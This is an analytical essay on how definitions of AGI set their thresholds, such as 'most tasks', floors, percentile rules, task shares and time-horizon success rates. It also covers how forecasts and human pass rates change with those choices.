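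The passages can be reconciled if Morris and colleagues mean to excuse only specialised or unusual failures. A system would then need to succeed at a very high share of tasks overall and fail at no ordinary ones, which is much more than the "most" in their rule. But they may have meant the search for failures as a quick check, since a system that fails many everyday tasks is unlikely to succeed at a high share overall. They expect less than 100 per cent because individual people also fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent.

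"Levels of AGI" calls metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, "key prerequisites" for generality, but its section on testing leaves open whether a system must always have them. A system that passes 95 tasks out of 100 but can't learn anything new is Competent if learning counts as one task among many, but not if it is a prerequisite.

### A floor, and all ten faculties

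In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind began to describe AGI in terms that sound closer to "all" than to "most". Morris and colleagues write in their jaggedness paper that the "floor level of general capability" determines a system's level of AGI, and they cite the Levels paper as the source. The change matters a great deal for uneven systems. Profile A's floor is its worst result, at the 5th percentile, but if the threshold is 60 per cent of tasks, its level depends on its sixth-best result, at the 92nd.

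The jaggedness paper is inconsistent about where the floor lies. One passage defines AGI as a floor "across all skills", which is the minimum rule. In the introduction, the floor is a baseline that can coexist with "lagging valleys of lower performance". If a system can fall below its floor on some skills, the rule is again a counting rule, which requires only an unstated share of skills to reach the floor. Morris and colleagues give formulas for a system's average and its jaggedness but none for the floor.

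On the two tests used to compare the Gemini models, the minimum score rose by 1.49 standard deviations from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, while the average rose by 0.89, so the newer model's progress looks larger under a minimum rule.

Morris and colleagues don't think a system's effects can be predicted from its floor alone. They suggest that a system with high peaks in some sectors could transform society long before its floor reaches AGI. But they doubt that a system whose floor is still at the Emerging level would have much effect, because work requires some minimum of memory or planning, however good the system is at mathematics. They suggest that replacing workers in particular sectors would take a floor of perhaps the Competent level, with peaks in the skills the job needs.

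Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties. This is less strict than requiring it to be above the median on every test, because each faculty has a single score. The simplest method they suggest is to combine the results of all the tests within a faculty, which allows strong results to offset weak ones. If a system's percentiles on four memory tests are 95, 90, 80 and 5, and the tester averages them, its memory score is 67.5 and it passes on memory despite its result on the fourth test.

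They also don't call such a system AGI. They write only that it "is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", and nobody has tested that prediction on AI systems.

### What "most" means in English

The rule's best-known wording is "most tasks", and the textbook meaning of "most" is "more than half". In a 2009 paper, the linguist Martin Hackl argued that "most" is the superlative of "many", as "tallest" is of "tall". On this analysis, "the system passed most of the tasks" compares the tasks it passed with the tasks it failed, while "the system passed more than half of the tasks" compares the tasks it passed with half the total. The two sentences are true in the same cases, but people have to check them in different ways.

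Hackl tested whether people process "most" and "more than half" differently by showing them arrays of coloured dots a few at a time. To judge "most", people only need to keep track of which colour is ahead, whereas "more than half" requires working out half the total. As this predicts, participants took longer with "more than half", though they were about equally accurate with both phrases.

Stephanie Solt (2016) found that writers in a large collection of American English usually used "more than half" for figures not far above 50 per cent and "most" for clearly higher ones. This difference could be a matter of style or implication, just as "some" often suggests "not all" without strictly meaning it.

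Milica Denić and Jakub Szymanik (2022) tested whether "most" means significantly more than half or only implies it. They used negative sentences, where such implications normally disappear. Suppose a system passes 55 tasks out of 100 and someone says it is not true that it passed most of them. The speaker is wrong if "most" means more than half, but may be right if it means significantly more than half. In two experiments, the stronger interpretation survived in negative sentences, which they take as evidence that it is part of the word's meaning.

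So a system that passes 55 per cent of tasks may not satisfy "most tasks" even in ordinary English. The experiments don't establish another threshold, though, and nothing in them suggests that "most" means as much as 90 per cent. Morris and colleagues expect "a very high percentage", which is more than "most" conveys.

"Most" can also be used in places where "more than half" cannot. "Like most things, it gets easier" is normal English, but "like more than half of things, it gets easier" is not. Solt argues that this is because "more than half" needs a scale on which one can measure halves, while "most" needs only a way to tell that one amount is clearly larger than another. People can therefore talk about "most cognitive tasks" without a list of those tasks or a way to count them, which may be part of why the word is so common in definitions of AGI.

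### Ninety per cent of every occupation

The most exact rule in recent use comes from a survey. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting) gave dates for AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- it can outperform the 90th percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, at 2025 levels of performance, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation
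- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour

The first condition combines two kinds of rule. Within an occupation it is a percentile-and-share rule with *p* at 90 and *s* at 90 per cent. Across occupations it is a minimum rule, since one failed occupation is enough to block the level. If Sₒ(90) is the share of tasks in occupation *o* on which the system reaches the 90th percentile, the condition is

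the smallest Sₒ(90) over all occupations ≥ 0.9.

Suppose there are only three occupations, with 100 tasks each.

| | Lawyers | Accountants | Translators | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 99 | 98 | 88 | 95% |
| System Y | 90 | 91 | 90 | 90.3% |

Under this definition, system Y is AGI and system X isn't, although X passes 14 more tasks. If the rule were 90 per cent of all tasks, both would qualify, and so would a system that did every task in nine equal-sized occupations and none in a tenth. The definition excludes such a system by requiring 90 per cent in every occupation.

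With more occupations, the rule becomes much stricter than "90%" suggests. If there are 500 non-physical occupations with 20 tasks each, which is close to the average number of tasks in the O*NET database of American jobs, a system must pass at least 18 tasks in every occupation. This example assumes that the system has the same chance of passing each task and that its failures are independent.

| Chance of passing each task | Chance of passing an occupation | Occupations failed, on average | Chance of passing all 500 |
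|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 162 | practically 0 |
| 95% | 92% | 38 | practically 0 |
| 98% | 99.3% | 3.5 | 3% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |

On these assumptions, a system needs to pass about 99 per cent of all tasks to have a good chance of qualifying. Real failures aren't independent, and the result depends on how they cluster. A system that fails exactly two tasks in each occupation qualifies with 90 per cent overall, but one that fails only three of the 10,000 tasks does not qualify if all three belong to the same occupation.

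Whether a system meets the rule also depends on how finely occupations are divided. If "lawyer" is split into "tax lawyer" and "patent lawyer", the system's share for all lawyers is a weighted average of its shares for the two kinds, so at least one of those two shares is no higher than the share for all lawyers. Splitting an occupation can therefore make the level harder to reach but never easier.

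A system that can't negotiate could still be AGI under a threshold of 90 per cent of the tasks in every occupation, as long as negotiating makes up less than a tenth of the tasks in each one. With the faculties that Burnell and colleagues use, a system can't make up for poor social cognition with good memory, but nothing guarantees that it can do any particular job.

Three parts of the definition are open to interpretation, one of which is who counts as the 90th percentile professional. This could be one person who is better overall than 90 per cent of colleagues, or whoever is at the 90th percentile on each task separately. The first reading sets a lower bar, because people who are excellent overall usually rank lower on any single task. If skills follow a bell curve and the correlation between skill at a single task and overall skill is 0.7, someone at the 90th percentile overall is at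 roughly the 82nd on a typical task.

The cost limit allows a system to cost five times as much as a person, so a system that only just met it would be AGI but would give employers no financial reason to use it. The definition also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each task or to all of them together. For example, a person might cost $100 for each of ten tasks, while the system costs $100 for nine of them and $5,000 for the tenth. The system's total is 5.9 times the human total, which exceeds the limit. If the limit applies to each task separately, the system meets it on nine of the ten, which is enough for a 90 per cent threshold.

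The forecasters were asked whether more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so when. The answer depends on the panellists' judgement rather than a test result, so those who read these clauses differently could vote differently on the same system.

The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that the panel would agree by 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

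These years are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the experts gave an 80 per cent chance. Without that condition, the chance of AGI is about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which would put even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians as one person's forecast. The date is late partly because the definition of AGI is so demanding. A footnote in the same post describes a different milestone, in which a commercial system outperforms the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This milestone sets a higher percentile and replaces the 90 per cent share with a phrase.

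### When only the share changes

Older surveys show how much forecasts depend on the required share. In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly automate. The median answers were 21.5 per cent at the time, 40 per cent within five years and 60 per cent within ten. Respondents gave even odds of reaching 90 per cent in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50.

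The last two figures are the most useful here because they differ only in the share of tasks. The respondents expected it to take 25 years to reach 90 per cent and another 25 to reach 99 per cent. They evidently thought the last tasks would be much harder than the rest. Their answers are eight years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence about when any of this will happen.

In a larger survey of AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, some respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable by the same standard. The even-odds date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Both dates were earlier than the previous year's answers of 2060 and 2164, but the date for occupations was still 69 years later than the date for tasks.

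A stricter definition can't explain the 69-year gap, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every task in every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than full automation of tasks. An occupation might involve more than its tasks, such as coordinating them or being trusted by clients, but that probably wouldn't account for 69 years. Framing is the more likely explanation, since people may picture writing an email or reading an X-ray when they think about tasks, and a surgeon or a head teacher when they think about occupations.

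Summaries of the survey have tended to use the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, notes that previous summary charts showed only the task question, and recommends combining the answers to both questions. This gives a fairer picture of what researchers believed, but it averages answers that are inconsistent for reasons that remain unexplained.

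If a forecast changes because the share of tasks rises from 90 to 99 per cent, both answers can be right, since the second question is harder. But if it changes because the question mentions jobs instead of tasks, at least one of the answers is unreliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition mentions both occupations and tasks, so its 2050 forecast can't be compared directly with the 2047 or 2116 forecasts.

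### Half the time, or four times in five

Measurements of AI systems can show how much harder it is to meet a stricter threshold, at least for software, while forecasts show what people expect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete, based on the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each AI agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent and 80 per cent time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

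| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), first estimate | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | beyond the reliable range | 3 h 6 min | – |

In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported the figures for o3 and GPT-5 from METR's results, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the figure for Mythos Preview. GPT-5 can do a one-hour software task if the required success rate is 50 per cent, but not if it is 80 per cent. The same is true of Opus 4.6 and a task that takes half a working day.

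One can estimate horizons for stricter requirements from the shape of the curve. METR uses a logistic curve, on which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, the two published horizons imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then gives a 90 per cent horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about 30 seconds. For Opus 4.6, the corresponding results are about 14 minutes and 9 seconds. The newer model would therefore be behind GPT-5 at 99 per cent, which is hard to believe.

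That result is probably due more to the curve than to the models. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate. METR expects the true trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 per cent.

There is also direct evidence that the curve fits short tasks badly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as the human time rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model's 80 per cent horizon falls in the 2-to-30-minute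 range, as GPT-5's does, a slight change in the required success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

The 50 per cent horizons have the opposite problem, because METR has few long tasks left that the best models fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Part of the drop from the earlier estimate of 14.5 hours came from METR correcting its statistical model. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

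Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is smaller than the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons in the table. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

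Horizons have been doubling so quickly that a stricter success rate delays a milestone by less than one might expect. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, based on METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a 5.5-fold gap closes in about nine months and a 13.8-fold gap in about fourteen. The nine-month estimate fits the recorded results. GPT-5 reached a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon longer than that.

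Forecasters underestimated this speed. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median forecast date for an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

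Faisal also reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A claim like that needs a success rate, because if 40 hours were the 50 per cent horizon, and the ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons were as large as for Opus 4.6, the 80 per cent horizon would be only about three hours. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article about why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, gives horizons of 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Those numbers are doubtful, since they would put GPT-6 well behind Mythos Preview and look very much like the ones for Opus 4.6.

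### How many tasks, and how often on each

A success rate of 50 per cent on two-hour tasks could mean that a system always completes half of them, or that it completes each one half the time. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

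Under a percentile-and-share rule that defines "most" as more than half, whether GPT-5 passes most of these tasks depends on how often it must succeed at each one. It passes two thirds of them if one success is enough, but only one third if it has to succeed every time. None of the definitions so far specifies how many attempts a system gets on each task, or how many must succeed.

People also fail at some tasks, which a fixed success rate doesn't take into account. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead looks for the task length at which an AI system's success rate equals that of METR's human participants. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result depends heavily on the human data. It is about 840,000 years, the figure in the title, but drops to 35.9 minutes if well-paid people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest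 tasks. The post therefore argues against treating horizons at any fixed success rate as a direct measure of human-level ability, though the estimated date for reaching that level moved only from early to late 2026.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tasks with internal OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs on their own research work. At 80 per cent success, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-based estimates are extrapolated from other benchmarks, so the exact multiples are uncertain. But METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

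### "Virtually all" and "essentially all"

Definitions of superintelligence usually raise the share of tasks along with the standard of performance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The Levels paper is unusual in raising only the percentile. It defines artificial superintelligence as outperforming 100 per cent of humans, but still on most tasks. If "most" means a simple majority, a system that beat everybody at 60 per cent of tasks and was ordinary at the rest would qualify.

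The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines one of its milestones as AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A reader of its blog complained that the definition is useless unless someone specifies what "virtually" means. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" at the speed of light, where 99 per cent is much harder than 98. (It takes about half as much energy again.)

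The complaint about the wording is fair. If "virtually all" means 95 per cent of the 18,796 tasks in O*NET, a system could fail about 940 of them. If it means 99 per cent, the system could still fail about 190, enough to make up nine whole occupations. The comparison with light speed is less convincing, because the energy a spaceship needs grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light, whereas a list of tasks is finite and the last one may or may not be especially hard.

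Leaving a threshold unspecified can affect a forecast, as a disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project shows. Both were predicting when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon this requires was one year, and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributes the gap partly to Kokotajlo thinking that less reliability is needed, and partly to different ways of counting time when many people work on a task in parallel.

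A factor of 125 is about seven doublings, or 31 months at Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months. In the group's model, this factor delays the milestone by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029, presumably because progress speeds up in the model. Kokotajlo's forecast was June 2028 and Lifland's was November 2029. Their different views of how fast AI is improving account for about four months of that gap, and the threshold accounts for nearly all the rest.

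## How many humans would pass

Applying the thresholds in AGI definitions to people is one way to see how demanding they are. Suppose all adults are ranked on each of ten equally weighted tasks. By definition, half are above the median on any one task. The number above the median on most of the ten tasks depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

### Unrelated abilities and identical ones

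If the ten abilities are independent, a person's results are like ten coin tosses, with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of passes and failures. One pattern has ten passes, ten have nine, 45 have eight, 120 have seven and 210 have six. The share of people above the median is therefore

- on all ten tasks, 1/1,024, or 0.1 per cent
- on at least nine, 11/1,024, or 1.1 per cent
- on at least six, 386/1,024, or 38 per cent

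At other percentiles the patterns aren't equally likely. If *p* is written as a fraction, the chance of reaching percentile *p* on at least *m* of *n* tasks is

the sum, for *k* from *m* to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*k* × *p*^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from *n*. For the 90th percentile on at least six tasks, the term for exactly six is 210 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or 0.0138 per cent. Seven or more passes add another 0.0009, for a total of about 0.015 per cent, or one person in 6,800.

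At the other extreme, abilities are perfectly correlated, so everyone has the same percentile on every task. Half of all adults then pass each of the three median rules, and 10 per cent reach the 90th percentile on at least six tasks.

### Where real abilities lie

Real cognitive abilities are partly correlated. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, report that twentieth-century researchers found average correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 between different mental abilities.

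A much larger dataset points to the lower end of that range. *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling* combines 49,959 correlations from 137 sets of tests to estimate how strongly tests of eight abilities correlate with a single general factor. These correlations range from 0.43 for retrieving memories quickly to 0.70 for acquired knowledge. If the general factor is all that two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that factor. Across the 28 pairs of abilities, these products average 0.32.

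The table assumes bell curves and the same correlation between every pair of tasks.

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median on all ten | 0.1% | 3.6% | 9.1% | 50% |
| Above the median on at least nine | 1.1% | 10.5% | 18.2% | 50% |
| Above the median on at least six | 38% | 44% | 45% | 50% |
| 90th percentile on at least six | 0.015% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 10% |

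In the column for 0.5, each result is the sum of a general part and a part specific to the task, drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. A person is above the median on a task when the general part is larger than the negative of the specific part. Passing all ten tasks means that the general part is the largest of eleven independent draws, which happens one time in eleven. By the same reasoning, every number of passes from zero to ten is equally likely, so two people in eleven pass at least nine tasks and five in eleven pass at least six.

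A longer list of tasks changes these results less than one might expect. With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between abilities, about 11 per cent of people are above the median on at least 90 tasks and about 41 per cent on at least 60. If abilities were independent, under 3 per cent would be above the median on at least 60 tasks and almost nobody on at least 90.

If "most tasks" means 60 per cent, a little under half of adults would pass the median rule against other adults. If it means 90 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent would. With a 90th-percentile threshold, only a few in a hundred would pass, even if "most" means 60 per cent. Individual tests are noisy, which lowers the correlations between them, so pass rates would probably be higher if each of the ten results combined several tests. But some abilities have little to do with each other. *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory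 as well as attention* reports a set of tests in which fewer than half the pairs correlated at 0.1 or more, though the researchers deliberately included some tasks with little connection to reasoning. Professional skills that take years of separate training may be closer to these weakly related tests.

### The average airman

Combining criteria shrinks a group faster than people tend to expect. The classic demonstration is Daniels's (1952) study of US Air Force personnel, *The "Average Man"?*, which used data on 4,063 men from a 1950 survey. Daniels chose ten body measurements that matter for clothing design and counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which usually covered the middle 25 to 30 per cent. Daniels then went through the measurements one at a time, eliminating the men who fell outside the average range.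 The last column below shows how many would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated, calculated from the number of men who were average on each.

| Measurement added | Men remaining | If measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 6 | 0.7 |
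| Waist | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are clearly related, since 28 men remained after five steps, rather than the six expected if the measurements were unrelated. But nobody was average on all ten measurements. Daniels checked 100 measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 were in the middle 40 per cent of the population.

Daniels's test differs from a percentile rule because a man could fail it by being too big as well as too small. Far more men would have been at least average on all ten measurements, about 370 (one in eleven) if the correlations between measurements were around 0.5. The study is better evidence that a "median human" system, one at exactly the 50th percentile on everything, would resemble hardly any actual person.

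In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac set minimum scores, as AGI definitions do. Gignac simulated 20 million people with three traits that predict success at work: intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The correlations between the traits came from earlier research and were close to zero, except for 0.42 between conscientiousness and emotional stability.

| Threshold on all three traits | Simulated people who pass | If the traits were unrelated |
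|---|---|---|
| The mean | 16% | 12.5% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 0.94% | 0.4% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 0.0085% (85 per million) | 0.0012% (12 per million) |
| 3 standard deviations above | 1 person in 20 million | practically nobody |

A single correlation of 0.42 raises the pass rate by about a quarter when the cutoff is the mean, and sevenfold when it is two standard deviations above the mean. Correlation also matters most under the strictest rules in the table for ten tasks. Gignac's figures are calculated from bell curves with these correlations, not from counts of actual people, and two of the traits are aspects of personality rather than abilities.

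### "Skilled adults" as a composite

These pass rates measure people against the general public. The Levels paper, however, requires Competent AGI to match the median skilled adult, which means the median lawyer on a law task and the median translator on a translation task.

Suppose a list has 100 tasks, ten from each of ten professions, and everyone has trained for one profession. A lawyer who is better than most lawyers at all ten legal tasks passes those ten and presumably fails the other 90. If the Competent level requires passing 60 per cent of the tasks, the lawyer would need to be as good as the median practitioner in six professions. Including everyday tasks doesn't help much. If 30 of the 100 tasks are common to all workers and each profession has seven of its own, the lawyer can pass at most 37.

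No individual could qualify as a Competent AGI on a list of tasks from many professions. A team with one median member of each profession could pass every task, so the standard is a composite of many specialists. A lawyer would be unskilled at most of the tasks and would therefore count as Emerging on the Levels scale, the rating Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT in 2023.

This consequence depends on the list of tasks. If the tasks are broad faculties such as memory and attention, nearly everyone has the skills, and the pass rates are close to those for the general public. But people often overlook the difference. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human. They explain this as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate it with Competent AGI. If the tasks are specialist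 work, however, Competent AGI is far beyond any single human. Shane Legg co-wrote both the report and the Levels paper.

### The argument that the bar is too high

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) concluded in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models are generally intelligent. They object to holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. According to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the university, Chen considers it a misconception that AGI must know everything and solve every problem, because "no individual human can do that". The researchers don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like mind, and they treat superintelligence as a separate question.

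Their argument compares how people judge machines with how they judge each other. We assume that other people have general intelligence, and we infer it from conversation and problem solving rather than by looking inside their heads. Language models now provide stronger evidence of the same kind than most individuals do, so refusing to draw the same conclusion is a double standard. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence:

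| Tier | Evidence | Do current models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | basic literacy and adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | yes |
| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | not required, since few humans meet it |

For the Turing-test tier, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment at the same university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

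The tiers include no list of tasks and no required share, so they aren't a percentile-and-share rule, and Chen and colleagues think any exact threshold is arbitrary. But if nearly every adult has general intelligence, as they argue, a rule that detects it should pass nearly every adult. The Competent level doesn't, even when the comparison group is the general public. A rule that requires the 10th percentile on at least six of ten tasks would pass 94 per cent of adults if the correlation between tasks is 0.5 and 97 per cent if it is 0.3.

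The weak step in the argument is inferring broad ability from a few impressive results. This inference works for people because their abilities are correlated. If the correlation between two tasks is 0.5, someone at the 99th percentile on one has a 91 per cent chance of being above the median on the other. At a correlation of 0.3, the chance is 77 per cent. An olympiad medal is therefore decent evidence about the medallist's other abilities.

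AI systems may not show the same correlations. On the figures used earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at about the 98th percentile in mathematics and the 15th on visual puzzles, though the puzzle percentile is doubtful. If the correlation is between 0.3 and 0.5, only 1 to 5 per cent of people that good at mathematics would be that bad at the puzzles. Judging a machine by evidence that would be enough for a person can therefore overestimate its breadth. The overestimate shrinks as models become less uneven, and Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both tests.

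### The replies

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions and that developers can train models for them, so high scores are weak evidence of flexibility in new situations. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin, people became less sure or withheld judgement while the models remained confident.

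That experiment is useful because it found a difference that a score based only on final answers would miss. Some of their other evidence is weaker or out of date. They rely on studies from 2023 for the claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs. They also play down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly recombining known techniques. A proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is much harder to dismiss. Genewein and colleagues include it in their list of AI results from 2026.

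In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by its ability to do nearly all the mental work "that a human can do", and then call it bias to expect abilities that involve a body. He argued that if the definition refers to human tasks, a disembodied alien might be intelligent without being an AGI. The Levels paper avoids this problem by excluding physical tasks. The phrase "a human" is also ambiguous. If it means any human, the tasks include everything that any specialist can do, and no individual meets the definition. If it means one typical human, the list is much shorter, and the argument from parity works better.

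In the same discussion, Will Conner called it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. Conner's condition would make autonomy mandatory, but a system that never acts unprompted can reach the required percentile on the required share of tasks, because testers set all the tasks.

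Other critics deny that behaviour, however good, is enough to show intelligence. Tim Maudlin imagined a table listing a suitable reply to every possible input, which would pass any typed test without being intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, we know that a human brain produced it, and Maudlin considers this a legitimate part of the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Turing.

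In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already have a sufficient explanation for what language models do, which is that developers optimised them to predict text. On this view, evidence of AGI would have to be behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. It is hard to see what could qualify, since everything a program does follows from its mechanism. If Maudlin or Vannacci is right, no test score could establish that a system is AGI, however strict the percentile threshold.

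One can also reject the assumption that people are generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues mention this view but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, singled out setting it aside as the important step. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues, questions whether humans are truly general and calls AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) takes the milder position that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the commentary's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

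### The case for the composite

A person can hold only one or two jobs, so it hardly matters to others that a good lawyer can't translate. An AI system can do many jobs at once. Genewein and colleagues point out that people can copy a system exactly, including what it has learned, and run as many copies as they have computers for. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They acknowledge that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, which would offset some of these savings.

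The effect of a system that can be copied depends on everything it can do, so it should be compared with all the specialists whose work it could take on. Genewein and colleagues expect that if many tasks still need people, those tasks will become economic bottlenecks.

A simple model shows how large the effect of a bottleneck can be. Suppose that AI does a share *S* of all work for free, that every product needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, and that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. Output per worker can then rise to at most

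1 / (1 − *S*)

times its previous level. A system that can do only legal work, at 10 per cent of the total, would raise output by at most 11 per cent, however many copies people ran. At 60 per cent the limit is 2.5 times the previous output, at 90 per cent it is 10 times, and at 99 per cent it is 100 times. The assumptions are crude, since people can often buy less of whatever is scarce. But they explain why someone interested in the whole economy would count specialist tasks that no individual could master.

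The composite is a poor guide to effects on a single profession. If a system matched only the median lawyer and failed 90 per cent of the listed tasks, copies of it could still take over much of the legal profession's work.

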